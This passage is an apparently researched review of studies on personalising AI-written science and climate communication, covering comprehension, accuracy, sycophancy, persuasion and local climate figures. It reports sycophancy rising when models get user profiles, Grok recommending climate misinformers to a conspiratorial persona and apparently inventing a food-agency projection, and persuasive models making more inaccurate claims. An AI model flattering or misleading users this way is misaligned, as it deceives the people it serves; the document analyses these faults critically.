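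Participants could score up to 12 comprehension points on each set of three summaries. They averaged 9.03 points (75%) with the expert-written summaries and 9.83 (82%) with the tailored ones, a difference of 0.80 points (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 1.39). With the tailored summaries, 27 people scored higher, 13 scored lower and 10 scored the same. The tailored summaries were also shorter, averaging 285 words compared with 398.

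Readers rated the tailored summaries higher on all nine qualities, including how well the summary explained unfamiliar ideas and how faithful it seemed to the abstract. But these ratings had almost no correlation with comprehension (at most 0.08 in either direction), whereas Guo and colleagues had found a weak positive relationship. On this evidence, a service that asks users "Was this helpful?" would learn little about whether they understood.

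The difference of 0.80 can't be credited to tailoring alone, for several reasons:

- Everyone read the expert-written summaries first, so practice may have helped with the second set. Chan and colleagues chose this order because skills gained from the chatbot might have carried over to the ordinary summaries. They found no steady improvement within either set, which makes practice less likely but doesn't exclude it.
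- The participants had talked to a chatbot about the abstract before reading the tailored summary. They spent more time on the subject and asked about whatever confused them, which could have helped even if they had then read a standard summary.
- The two kinds of summary differed in author, length and style as well as tailoring. The study had no group that read an untailored summary by GPT-5.2.
- GPT-5.2 had seen the test. The instructions printed in the paper's appendix gave it the comprehension questions and required a summary from which a careful reader could deduce every correct answer. They also told it to avoid statements that would support the wrong options.

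The last problem seems the most serious. It is partly offset because the expert-written summary also had to contain the answers to the questions. But the experts did not write their summary around those questions, and a shorter text that is written around them should make the answers easier to find. A climate service can't write its text this way, because it doesn't know in advance what its reader will need to remember.

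Of the 13 people whose scores fell, eight lost only a point, which could be chance. Chan and colleagues read the conversations of the other five. In one, the review had found little or no effect of childcare programmes on children's diet or physical activity. The chatbot described what such programmes usually include, and the participant then chose answers opposite to the review's conclusions. Another participant asked only for definitions and later missed questions about the results. In a third case, the chatbot mentioned that a treatment was recommended for children over two, and the participant gave that age group when asked about a safety concern for children under two.

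In the first case, a true explanation can mislead. For example, a description of how flood barriers work could leave a beginner believing that a particular barrier had worked, even if a study found that it hadn't. Putting the finding before the background might help, though this study didn't test that.

The study also gives little guidance on what information about readers a service should collect. Education, health literacy, age and sex did not predict who would benefit from the interactive version, but with 50 participants, the study could have detected only a fairly strong relationship.

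### What a reader profile did to the summaries

In a separate experiment without readers, Chan and colleagues had five models summarise the same kind of abstract with and without information about a participant. For some summaries, the models received a list of the person's survey answers on topics such as education, income, health knowledge and use of AI. For others, they received a "backstory", a short first-person account that GPT-5.2 had written from those answers. In further versions, the models also received information on how the same person, or a similar one, had dealt with an earlier abstract.

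Software split each summary into atomic claims and sorted them into two groups. Claims that restated the abstract received a faithfulness score. Claims that went beyond it, such as definitions or background, received a factuality score based on five passages retrieved from PubMed, a database of medical research. For both scores, a supported claim earned 1, a partly supported one 0.5 and an unsupported one 0. The table gives the average faithfulness score, then the average factuality score.

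| Model | No profile | Survey answers | Backstory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.976 / 0.642 | 0.952 / 0.509 | 0.923 / 0.488 |
| GPT-4o | 0.952 / 0.671 | 0.940 / 0.515 | 0.918 / 0.582 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.964 / 0.606 | 0.935 / 0.505 | 0.923 / 0.589 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.943 / 0.628 | 0.938 / 0.550 | 0.930 / 0.530 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.919 / 0.596 | 0.865 / 0.456 | 0.864 / 0.534 |

Both scores fell for every model when it was given either kind of profile. GPT-5.2's scores are equivalent to about 3.6 unverified claims out of ten explanation claims without a profile, 4.9 with survey answers and 5.1 with a backstory. These figures are approximate because partly supported claims get half marks, so 3.6 could mean three or four claims with no support, or about seven with partial support.

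An unverified claim may still be true, because the check looked only at five short passages from medical research, and researchers rarely stop to explain what a kidney does. The simplest explanations, which a beginner needs most, may therefore be the hardest to verify this way. Three medical experts also judged a sample of 77 claims, and the checking model agreed with their majority 91% of the time. This supports the model's reading of the evidence, but the search may still have missed relevant evidence.

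The faithfulness scores are probably too high. Under the sorting instructions, a claim belonged in the first group only if the abstract explicitly supported it. A claim with "stronger wording" than the abstract belonged in the second group, along with definitions and background. An overstated finding could therefore lower the factuality score without lowering the faithfulness score. Faithfulness would have been lower if it had been measured over all the claims in a summary.

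The prompts also differed in more than the profile. Those without a profile required the models to use only the content of the abstract. Those with survey answers or a backstory didn't, which may explain some of the extra explanation. The results with a similar person's history suggest that the missing rule wasn't the only cause. Those prompts did require a summary "grounded only in the target abstract", and GPT-5.2 still scored only 0.947 for faithfulness and 0.533 for factuality with one similar person's history. But they also invited definitions, examples and background, which somewhat contradicted that requirement.

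But the profiles made the summaries more relevant. Participants had marked the terms for which they wanted a definition, background or an example. GPT-5.2's summaries met 33% of these requests without a profile and 55% with survey answers as the profile. The share of participants' own questions that the summaries answered rose from 43% to 56%, counting each partial answer as half.

GPT-5.2 was less successful at matching a reading level. With survey answers, its summaries missed the target by an average of 3.6 school grades, compared with 4.0 without them. The target was a rough guess based on health websites the participant had recently used.

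Turning survey answers into a backstory had no consistent advantage, and it added a risk with one small model. A judging model found that about 6.5% of the summaries Qwen3 4B wrote when given a backstory reinforced a bias about a social group, compared with none when it was given the plain survey answers. The judging model agreed with the majority of human experts on only 60% of the summaries they reviewed, so the exact rate is unreliable.

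Nobody tested readers on the summaries in this second experiment. The improvement in comprehension and the loss of verified content were therefore measured on different texts, and the study can't show whether the added explanations helped or hindered comprehension.

### Choosing climate actions

Remshard and colleagues tested a tailored model on climate knowledge directly. They randomly divided their 1,201 participants into four groups: the two described earlier, which talked to GPT-4.1 with or without a profile and impact data, one that searched the web without AI summaries, and one that did nothing. Everyone then ranked 14 actions by how much they reduce a person's emissions, and said how likely they were to take them. The ranking error is the average distance, in places, between a participant's position for an action and its true one:

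ranking error = sum of |participant's rank − true rank| ÷ 14

| Group | Ranking error | Intention to take high-impact actions (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored model with impact data | 4.01 | 3.56 |
| Plain model | 4.23 | 3.43 |
| Web search | 4.18 | 3.36 |
| No intervention | 4.26 | 3.40 |

The tailored model's group ranked the actions significantly better than the plain model's group and the group that did nothing, but not significantly better than the web search group (p = 0.057). All the differences are small. Putting the 14 actions in random order would give an expected error of (14² − 1) ÷ (3 × 14), or about 4.64 places. The group that did nothing was 0.38 places better than that, and the tailored model's group was 0.63 places better. After conversations averaging nearly six minutes, people still had most of the order wrong. When they only had to label each action's effect as small,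 moderate or large, the groups did not differ significantly.

People who used the tailored model had significantly stronger intentions than those who searched the web, but not significantly stronger than those who used the plain model. Better rankings did not explain the stronger intentions, so the conversation may have motivated people in some way other than by correcting their knowledge. Intentions also don't reliably predict what people later do.

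The experiment can't show whether tailoring helped people learn, as Remshard and colleagues acknowledge. The tailored model had both the impact data and the profile, and the plain model had neither. Separating their effects would take two more groups, one whose model had only the data and one whose model had only the profile.

The better rankings seem more likely to have come from the data, because the impact classifications given to the model came from the same study that supplied the correct order for the test. The test also had one correct order for everyone, whereas tailoring is useful because the best action differs from person to person. A renter still had to rank heat pumps even if the model had avoided the subject, so good tailoring could lower a person's score.

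In a fairer test, researchers would ask participants which action would cut *their own* emissions most, and calculate the right answer from each person's home, travel and diet. They would also check the chatbot's statements, since an average ranking shows what people took from a conversation, not whether everything in it was correct.

### What tailoring gains and costs

The best-supported benefit of tailoring is relevance. A model given a profile of the reader explains more of the terms that person finds difficult and answers more of their questions. Tailoring plausibly improves understanding too, but neither experiment with real readers isolates its effect, and simplification without tailoring also helped in Google's much larger study. On the climate question, access to good emissions data may matter more than information about the reader.

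The drawback is that more of the answer comes from outside the source. In the health summaries, restated findings mostly stayed faithful to the source, and faithfulness fell more in the added explanations. It is not known how many of those explanations were false. In *CWF*, Fu, Tang and colleagues (2026) built a test that scores popular science writing for both audience fit and accuracy. They also warn that more personalisation often brings simplifications that raise the risk of distortion. In *When Personalization Misleads* (2026), small models simulating learners were on average 10.5% less accurate when a personalised model taught them, though simulated learners may not behave like people.

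A climate service could keep the statements of the finding the same for every reader, such as the range, the emissions condition and the degree of certainty, and let the model adapt only the explanation around them. Wen and Lee (2026) apply a similar approach to fact-checking in *Same Verdict, Different Readers*. Their system takes an existing explanation of why a claim is true or false and rewrites it for each reader, and they report high factual fidelity. Their readers were also simulated, so the method still needs a trial with people, ideally one that tests both comprehension and accuracy on the same texts.

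## Fitting the message to the reader's beliefs and history

Tailoring an answer to a reader's beliefs can change which finding the reader gets, whereas tailoring it to their knowledge mostly affects how much of a finding they can follow. If a reader distrusts scientists, a model tailoring its answer to them may explain the evidence in a way they will accept, or it may leave out the evidence and write what they would like to hear.

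### Framing and facts

Framing is how a message presents a finding, such as what it opens with and whose interests it mentions. An answer about sea level can open with the cost of flood defences for a taxpayer and with salt marshes for a birdwatcher, and still give both the same IPCC ranges. Giving them different ranges would change the facts, but in many cases the line between framing and changing the facts is less clear.

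A short answer can include only some of the true facts, and it makes sense to choose those that bear on the reader's doubts. Someone who thinks the sun is causing the warming needs evidence about causes more than another sea-level figure. But a reader who dislikes climate policy and sees only the projected range for very low emissions will underestimate the risk.

Recommending sources the reader already trusts can also either help or mislead them. A farmer may believe a farming union more readily than a UN panel, and the union's page on drought may be accurate. But a system that selects sources only because the reader trusts them will tend to pick ones that already agree with the reader.

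A model can also present a settled question as open. Scientists are still working out how far the sea will rise, but a model might write that they are still debating whether it will rise, which is false, and a hurried reader may not notice the difference. Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* gives a subtler example from Grok, xAI's chatbot. Grok wrote that "extreme rhetoric on both sides muddies the water" and rejected the claims that everyone will die and that climate change is a hoax. Both claims are false, but pairing them suggests that the evidence supports a position halfway between them.

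The question in that case was whether climate change is an urgent threat, which depends partly on values, so some hedging was reasonable. The slant also may not have come from tailoring. According to NCSE's *What We're Up Against*, the climate scientist Andrew Dessler suspected that xAI had programmed this version, Grok 3, to give a "both sides" answer. Testers need to see how the model answers without a reader profile to tell a developer's slant from an effect of the profile.

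### Sycophancy and where it comes from

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to produce answers the user is likely to agree with. Agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong or the claim needs qualifying. A user who says that sea level changed long before factories existed is right, and the model should agree. If the user adds that humans therefore can't be causing today's rise, the model should correct that.

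Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted only such inappropriate agreement and looked for its origins in three places.

Developers train models on people's choices between pairs of answers, and a common explanation of sycophancy is that people choose the answer that flatters them. In three public collections of such choices, the preferred answer was more agreeable than the other more often than it was less agreeable, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. In all three, the most common result was that both answers were equally agreeable, and the preference for agreement was often strongest where the user was right. This weakens the common explanation, though a model could still learn from cases of correct agreement that agreement is rewarded in general.

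Developers also use models as automated graders during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small model trained on rules that stressed these values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% when the rules stressed the opposite. The researchers had picked 20 values likely to increase inappropriate agreement, and 20 random values gave mixed results. The experiment shows that grading rules can cause sycophancy, but it doesn't establish how often they do.

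The user profile had the largest effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues wrote 3,298 messages, each designed to draw inappropriate agreement from a model talking to a particular invented person. They gave the messages to 14 models with and without a one-paragraph profile of that person. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points, from roughly 22% to 29%. The rate rose for every model, by between 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the models were responding to the match between the person and the message.

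When the models had no user profile, they agreed inappropriately with 34% of the messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% for the most open users. Many of the sceptics a climate service wants to reach are probably in the closed group. A profile still had an effect, though a weaker one, when a long conversation separated it from the message.

*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found a different result with exam questions. The models' accuracy fell when users stated a wrong answer, but adding a user profile generally did not make the models agree with that answer more often. The profile made no significant difference for eight of nine models on philosophy questions and seven of nine on law. One likely reason is that exam questions have little to do with the user's life, whereas Bhattacharjee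 and colleagues wrote each message to suit the person in the profile. If so, climate is a risky subject, because many people's views on it are closely tied to their politics. Testing the nine models separately can also miss a small effect that a pooled test would find.

Stored memory may make the problem worse. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested three memory systems on conversations in which users expressed plausible misconceptions about science, medicine and morals. Sycophancy rates were up to 40% higher with these systems than when the model had the full conversation in its prompt. The researchers attribute this mainly to the systems saving snippets of what the user said and losing the correction that followed. For example, a system might store "thinks volcanoes emit more carbon dioxide than people" and discard the model's explanation of why that is wrong.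 The misconception would then appear in the next conversation as a fact about the user.

### Two personas, three chatbots

Global Witness' *AI chatbots share climate disinformation and recommend climate denialists to susceptible personas* (2025) reports a test by the campaign group around COP30, the UN climate conference of November 2025. Its researchers opened conversations with Grok, ChatGPT and Meta AI as one of two personas, neither of which mentioned climate. The "conspiratorial" persona disliked scientists, doubted that Covid-19 was real, thought vaccines were dangerous, had opposed lockdowns and preferred to get information from online influencers. The "conventional" persona held the opposite views and preferred to get information from institutions and mainstream media.

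Each persona then asked the same seven questions. Five were about what would interest the user about COP30, whether to worry more about the climate or the economy, whom to trust on climate, whether to stop using the chatbot because of its energy and water use, and whether oil and gas companies should be at the conference. The other two were requests for social media posts that would get a lot of engagement. The chatbots differed in their answers about whom to trust.

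| Chatbot | Conventional persona | Conspiratorial persona |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | Climate scientists and journalists | "Climate truth-tellers", including people whom the fact-checking organisation DeSmog lists as climate misinformers |
| ChatGPT | Climate scientists, international institutions, reputable media | A statement of the scientific consensus, climate scientists, then sceptics with warnings |
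| Meta AI | Climate activists and official bodies, among others | Much the same list |

Grok's answers also changed most on the other questions. It gave the conventional persona reasonable climate information but told the conspiratorial one, "you'll feel policy pain long before any weather pain". It also seems to have invented evidence to suit that reader. It said the UN's food agency had projected that net zero policies would cause a 15% shortfall in calories by 2030, but Global Witness could not find this projection. It also offered "real farmer stories" from social media posts that apparently do not exist. ChatGPT's answers mostly stayed close to the science, though one listed whether the sky is getting warmer among the questions in the background of the conference.

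The test was small, with 42 main answers from three chatbots, two personas and seven questions. Global Witness mentions no repeat runs, although a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. The researchers sometimes accepted a chatbot's offer to continue, so the conversations were not identical. Global Witness, which campaigns on climate, also judged the answers itself. The Nerve, a news site, read the same results and placed ChatGPT "close behind" Grok, a harsher judgment than Global Witness's own account, which describes the warnings ChatGPT added.

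The test also lacked a persona-free conversation for comparison, so it can't show how far each persona moved the answers from the chatbot's usual ones. Another weakness is that the conspiratorial persona had in effect asked for influencers, so listing them partly followed a stated preference, though that doesn't excuse calling them truth-tellers. ChatGPT named some climate sceptics too, but warned the user that scientists dispute many of their claims.

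No later retest seems to have been published, and all three companies have changed their models since. The result is best read as evidence that a mainstream chatbot could infer someone's climate views from their views on vaccines and change the facts it presented to match, while another given the same information did not.

### Measuring errors that a profile causes

If a model with a profile gives a wrong answer, the profile may not be to blame, because the model might have made the same mistake without it. *When Personalization Misleads* therefore defines an error caused by personalisation by comparing two answers. For a question x and user information u,

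error(x, u) = 1 if the model's most probable answer to x is right without u and wrong with u, and 0 otherwise.

This definition counts the answers that a profile makes wrong but leaves out those it corrects. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 questions right without a profile. With the profile, it gets ten of those 80 wrong but corrects four earlier mistakes. The definition gives ten errors, although the number of right answers falls by only six.

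The paper also proposes an explanation inside the model. While it processes a prompt, a model computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Adding the user's history changes the hidden state h by

shift = h(question and history) − h(question alone)

A simplified hidden state might have only two numbers, the first for how strongly it favours the correct fact and the second for the style of the answer. Without the history, it is (0.9, 0.2). If the history shifted it by (0, 0.5), only the style would change. A shift of (−0.6, 0.5) would change the style equally but also reduce support for the fact from 0.9 to 0.3. The paper argues that real shifts often change both, because models do not keep facts and user preferences fully separate.

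The reader's history moved the hidden states further when the personalised answer was wrong than when it was right. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a wrong answer contains different words from the right one, so its hidden states would differ whatever caused the error.

The researchers built PFQABench to measure the problem, using 1,000 questions for 500 simulated users with long chat histories. Half the questions depend on that history, for example by asking about something the user mentioned earlier. The other half are general knowledge questions whose answers should be the same for everyone. The researchers chose general questions that resembled a user's past chats but could not be answered from them. The results therefore apply to difficult cases and don't show how often personalisation causes errors in ordinary use.

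Their proposed correction works in three steps:

1. The software finds the layer of the model where adding the history most changes the probability of the correct answer.
2. A small classifier reads the hidden state at that layer and estimates the risk that the history is interfering with a fact.
3. If the risk is high, the software subtracts the shift. If it is low, the software only nudges the hidden state towards facts or towards the user's history, depending on the estimate.

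The table shows the share of questions Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly when its prompt included a summary of the user. "Full removal" subtracts the shift only when the risk is high, "gentle steering" only nudges the model, and "mixed" is the three-step method above.

| Correction | Questions about the user | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.2% | 17.2% |
| Full removal | 37.6% | 80.8% |
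| Gentle steering | 48.4% | 20.8% |
| Mixed | 46.4% | 75.2% |

The improvement on general knowledge is large, but the starting point was low partly because of the prompts. Every personalised prompt told the model to answer from the user's history or a summary of it. The answers to the general questions weren't there, so a model that followed the instruction would get them wrong. An ordinary chat service would more likely supply the profile as background and let the model ignore it.

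The correction may also work simply by recognising general questions and removing the history's effect on them, without separating facts from preferences. Subtracting the shift restores the hidden state that the model would have had at that layer without the history. The researchers trained the classifier on general questions where the history had made answers worse and personal questions where it had improved them, so the classifier may just have learned to tell the two types of question apart. If so, a service could get much of the benefit by leaving the profile out of the prompt for factual questions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues make a similar suggestion. This would be useful for a climate service built on a commercial model, since the published correction needs access to hidden states that companies don't normally provide.

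Leaving out the user's profile is harder when a question needs both personal and factual information. The answer to "Will rising seas affect my house?" depends on the user's address and on sea-level projections, which should not vary with the user's opinions. PFQABench separates personal questions from factual ones, so it doesn't test questions that combine the two.

The 10.5% average drop in accuracy among simulated learners, mentioned earlier, also has more than one possible cause. The learners were models with 1 or 3 billion parameters playing a middle-school pupil, and the teachers were open models with 7 to 32 billion. The ordinary teacher was instructed to be factual and to explain the answer in detail, step by step, as if to a beginner, while the personalised teacher was instructed to answer concisely from the chat history. A pupil would probably learn less from the second teacher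 even if the history were harmless. The correction recovered an average of 7 percentage points, but the study included no human learners, and the main tests used only models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, far smaller than those behind the leading chat services.

### When persuasion is the goal

Some services tailor messages to change people's minds. The largest study of how this affects accuracy is about politics. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models, which was instructed to move them towards an assigned position. Software checked 466,769 of the models' claims, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

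The most persuasive instruction was to concentrate on facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. It also lowered the share of accurate claims made by the most persuasive models.

| Model | Accurate claims, other instructions | Accurate claims, facts-and-evidence instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 78% | 62% |
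| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions produced 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7% of them inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16%. The most persuasive combinations therefore produced between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one across all conditions.

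Models were more persuasive when they made more claims, but they also tended to get more of those claims wrong. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have made the models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. More persuasive models also weren't always less accurate. Among models with the same conversational training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

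Tailoring messages by telling the model what a participant thought and why, or by training it on such information, made it only 0.43 points more persuasive on average, and no method added more than a point. This suggests that a campaign would gain little by fitting its arguments to each person's beliefs.

The researchers drew many of their issues from 15 main areas, including climate and environment, but participants rated political opinions rather than scientific claims. The models also had to defend whichever side they were assigned, which sometimes means arguing with weak evidence. A model explaining the causes of warming can use stronger evidence, so its accuracy might fall less. Nobody seems to have run the same test on climate science.

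### Headlines that sceptics will open

Tailoring to beliefs can also bring accurate information to people who would otherwise avoid it. In *Using generative AI to increase sceptics' engagement with climate science*, Bago, Muller and Bonnefon had Llama 3 rewrite the headlines of climate articles from trustworthy outlets. Each new headline had to be true to the article and could not contradict the beliefs of someone who thinks climate change isn't happening. For example, "Aircraft turbulence is worsening with climate change. Studying birds could help" became "Birds may hold the key to predicting turbulent skies".

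About 2,000 Americans saw a simulated social media feed with either the original or the rewritten headlines. They voted each headline up or down and bookmarked ten to read later. Among the 469 sceptics, rewriting raised upvotes by 11 percentage points and bookmarks by 7, though the rise in bookmarks was not statistically significant when the sceptics were analysed alone. Rewriting had no significant effect on people who already accepted that humans cause climate change.

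Everyone then read one of the climate articles they had bookmarked. Their beliefs moved towards the scientific consensus by 0.8 to 2.7 points on 100-point scales, with no sign that the shift depended on which headline they had seen. So the rewritten headlines got more sceptics to choose an article but did not make it more convincing. In two of four analyses, sceptics regretted their choice more if a rewritten headline had led them to bookmark the article, perhaps because it was gloomier than they expected.

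Bago and colleagues kept the headlines accurate by discarding many of them. Llama 3 had rated all 58 of its chosen headlines as not misleading. The researchers dropped 11 that failed to appeal to sceptics, and a professional fact-checker using a deliberately strict standard rejected 19 of the remaining 47. A service that relied on the model's own ratings would have published those 19.

The rewritten turbulence headline is accurate but no longer mentions climate change, so people who never open the article would not learn of the connection. Another rewrite has a more serious problem. The original headline said that climate science is sound and that a satellite timelapse does not disprove sea-level rise, while the new one was "Experts say satellite images alone cannot detect sea level rise". A sceptic who read only the new headline could take it as support for doubting the rise. Whether such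 headlines do more good than harm depends on how many people click, which the experiment did not measure because it made everyone read an article.

### Conversations with sceptics

A chatbot can also respond directly to a person's doubts. Czarnek and colleagues, in *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, asked people for their main reservation about climate change. Of the 1,947 who gave one, 15% said that the causes are natural, 10% felt overwhelmed and 8% worried about the economic effects of climate policy. One group then discussed their reservations with a model meant to address them. Two other groups discussed something irrelevant, and one of these then read a standard message about the scientific consensus.

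The tailored conversation made people less convinced of their reservation, but the consensus message did not. Both made general attitudes more favourable to climate action, the conversation more so. The conversation also worked on Republicans, though less than on Democrats and independents. About 35 to 40% of the effect remained after a month.

It isn't clear how much of this came from tailoring. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a written message from the same model, while using information about the person added almost nothing. The consensus message may have done worse because it was short and fixed. But addressing someone's stated reservation tailors the message more closely than adding a profile to a prompt, so it could have helped more than the methods Hackenburg and colleagues used.

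Hornsey and colleagues at the University of Queensland got weaker results from conversations between climate sceptics and ChatGPT. Scimex's *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?* describes the changes as small, inconsistent and prone to fade, and Remshard and colleagues report that they had disappeared after two weeks. Hornsey and colleagues measured scepticism in general, whereas Czarnek and colleagues measured one reservation that the conversation had addressed, which may be easier to change. Hornsey and colleagues also used a different comparison, a press release about a climate report.

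Other experiments also produced mixed results. Tech Policy Press describes one in which conversations with GPT-4o made people less certain of most unsupported beliefs, but not of their beliefs about the causes of climate change. The Wisconsin Energy Institute's *Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change* reports that sceptics in an earlier GPT-3 study were disappointed by the conversation but ended it closer to the scientific consensus. Adjusting the answers to please them might have prevented that shift.

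Tailored conversations with a language model can be both persuasive and accurate. In a study of 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory, such conversations reduced the belief by an average of 20% for at least two months, and fact-checkers found 99% of a sample of the model's claims to be true, as the Science Media Centre reports. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations worked equally well when people thought they were talking to a human expert, so the arguments seem to matter more than who people think is making them. The method can also increase belief in conspiracies, as *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) reports.

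### Telling harmful tailoring from harmless

In the harmful cases, nothing outside the conversation determined what the model presented as fact. Which sources Grok treated as reliable depended on the persona's views. Hackenburg and colleagues' models were defending a position, and no one checked their claims before participants read them. By contrast, Bago and colleagues started from a published article and had a person compare every headline with it. This difference is another reason to keep the finding the same for every reader and change only the explanation, as suggested earlier.

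*PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models use stored memories, treats sycophancy as a fault in answers that should be neutral, factual and independent of the user's beliefs. This criterion offers a way to decide which parts of an answer a user's profile may influence. The profile should not change the projected range of sea-level rise for 2100, but it can inform advice on whether to buy a house near the sea, which depends on the buyer's money, plans and attitude to risk. Most real questions involve both facts and personal advice, so a service would have to decide claim by claim whether the profile should matter.

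If a reader has said that the climate has always changed and that net zero costs too much, a service could reuse the earlier plain-language account of sea-level rise and change only the text before and after it. It might open with "You're right that sea level changed naturally long before there were factories", which accepts the true part of what the reader said. It could end with "Whether emissions cuts are worth the cost is a political question, and it can't be answered with these figures."

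A service can test for harmful tailoring by asking the same question with a sceptical profile, with a concerned profile and with no profile, several times each. A checker then splits the answers into individual claims and compares them. If two answers contradict each other on a fact, at least one is wrong. If a claim appears for only one reader, someone has to judge whether leaving it out would change the other reader's conclusion. This is essentially Global Witness's design with a no-profile control and repeat runs added. The test would miss an error that appears in every answer, so it can't replace checking the claims against a source.

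## Local figures and sensitive local data

An answer about sea level should give the figure for the reader's address, regardless of the reader's opinions. This creates two problems. First, temperature, rainfall and flood risk can differ greatly over short distances, so a service can easily give the wrong local figure. Second, to give the right one, the service has to handle data that could harm people if others saw or misused it, such as the position of a home, its flood risk, or what a community knows about its land. Researchers have measured the first problem in several ways, but concern about the second rests almost entirely on argument.

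### Why a town needs its own figure

A climate model divides the world into grid cells and calculates one temperature for each. If the cells are 100 km wide, a port and a mountain village 50 km inland can be given the same temperature. *Linking Global to Regional Climate Change*, a chapter of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment by Doblas-Reyes, Sörensson and colleagues, concludes that simulations need cells of about 10 km or smaller to represent sea breezes and mountain winds realistically. Cells of around 1 km help with short, heavy downpours. Even with smaller cells, a model can get a local process wrong. Statistical corrections based on past measurements often help, but they can introduce implausible changes.

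Terrain affects local temperatures because air is generally colder higher up. ERA5, a widely used record of past weather that combines observations with forecasts from a weather model, has grid cells of 0.25°, or about 28 km from north to south. *Climate-informed cryospheric reanalysis via hierarchical Bayesian data assimilation* (2026), a study of snow and ice, adjusts ERA5 temperatures for single sites by subtracting 6.9 °C for every kilometre of extra height. At that rate, a village 600 m above the average height of its cell would be about 4 °C colder than the cell's value. Cities also differ from their surroundings, and Doblas-Reyes and colleagues expect that future urban growth will in some cases raise minimum temperatures in cities by as much as global warming does.

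On coasts, the land may be sinking while the sea rises, and people on the shore experience the sum of the two. *Global subsidence of river deltas* (Ohenhen, Shirzaei and colleagues, 2026) used satellite radar to measure land movement in 40 deltas between 2014 and 2023. In 18 of them, the land was sinking faster on average than the sea in that region was rising. If the sea rises by 4 mm a year and the land sinks by 8 mm, the water rises 30 cm against a sea wall in 25 years, and only 10 cm of that comes from the sea. Sinking rates also vary within a delta, and some parts are rising, so even a delta-wide figure can be wrong for one district.

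A flood estimate also depends on the starting sea level. Seeger and Minderhoud (2026), in *Sea level much higher than assumed in most coastal hazard assessments*, found that over 90% of the studies they reviewed took sea level from a model of the Earth's gravity instead of from measurements. Measured coastal sea level is on average 0.2 to 0.3 m higher than the modelled level, and over 1 m higher in parts of Southeast Asia and the Indo-Pacific. Starting from the measured level, a rise of 1 m would put up to 37% more land below sea level (Nature Asia, 2026), although the projected rise itself stays the same. A chatbot that faithfully summarises a study based on the gravity model would repeat its underestimate.

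Many countries have few measurements with which to correct a model. SOFF's *Annual Programme Narrative Progress Report* (2026), from a UN fund for weather observations, states that only 9% of the required surface stations in the least developed countries and small island states report to international standards. In 39 fragile and conflict-affected states, just seven surface stations are reporting. A temperature map of such a region still has a value in every cell, but much of the map is interpolated, and a reader can't tell this from the numbers.

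### Asking models for the temperature in July

*Climate Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Kuznetsov, Grassi and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurately models give local climate figures without documents or tools. The researchers asked for the average July air temperature from 1991 to 2020 at 15,395 land points spaced 1° apart. In the main runs, they gave each model the coordinates and, where available, the nearest city, region and country, and asked for a single number. They put each question to each model ten times, averaged the answers and compared the result with ERA5.

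They report two measures of error:

bias = sum of (answer − ERA5 value) ÷ number of places

RMSE = √(sum of (answer − ERA5 value)² ÷ number of places)

Bias shows whether a model tends to be too warm or too cold. Root-mean-square error (RMSE) shows how large the errors are. Squaring the errors stops warm and cold ones from cancelling out and gives large ones extra weight. If a model is 1 °C too warm in one town and 7 °C too cold in another, its bias is −3 °C and its RMSE is 5 °C.

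Across 17 model configurations, most RMSEs were between 3 and 6 °C. GPT-5 had the lowest, 3.49 °C. A version of ClimateGPT, a model with extra training on climate texts, had the highest, 10.20 °C, so such training evidently doesn't guarantee accurate local temperatures. The models reproduced the broad pattern of hot deserts and cold high latitudes, but their errors grew sharply with altitude, as these results for two of the better models show.

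| Altitude | Share of points | GPT-5: RMSE / bias (°C) | GPT-OSS 120B: RMSE / bias (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–500 m | 60.5% | 1.93 / −0.14 | 3.07 / −1.39 |
| 500–1,000 m | 19.2% | 2.30 / +0.61 | 3.27 / −0.34 |
| 1,000–1,500 m | 10.3% | 3.11 / +1.50 | 3.44 / +0.21 |
| 1,500–2,000 m | 3.9% | 5.23 / +3.76 | 4.28 / +0.89 |
| 2,000–2,500 m | 2.3% | 8.49 / +7.27 | 5.58 / +3.02 |
| 2,500–3,000 m | 1.4% | 11.66 / +10.64 | 7.37 / +5.12 |
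| 3,000–3,500 m | 0.6% | 12.44 / +10.92 | 9.45 / +6.95 |
| 3,500–4,000 m | 0.5% | 11.24 / +8.58 | 10.29 / +5.41 |
| Above 4,000 m | 1.5% | 11.29 / +9.47 | 9.47 / +5.68 |

About a tenth of the points lie above 1,500 m, and they account for roughly two-thirds of GPT-5's total squared error. Overall, GPT-5's estimates were too warm by an average of 0.88 °C. The paper's text describes this as a cold bias, but the altitude results also average about +0.9 °C.

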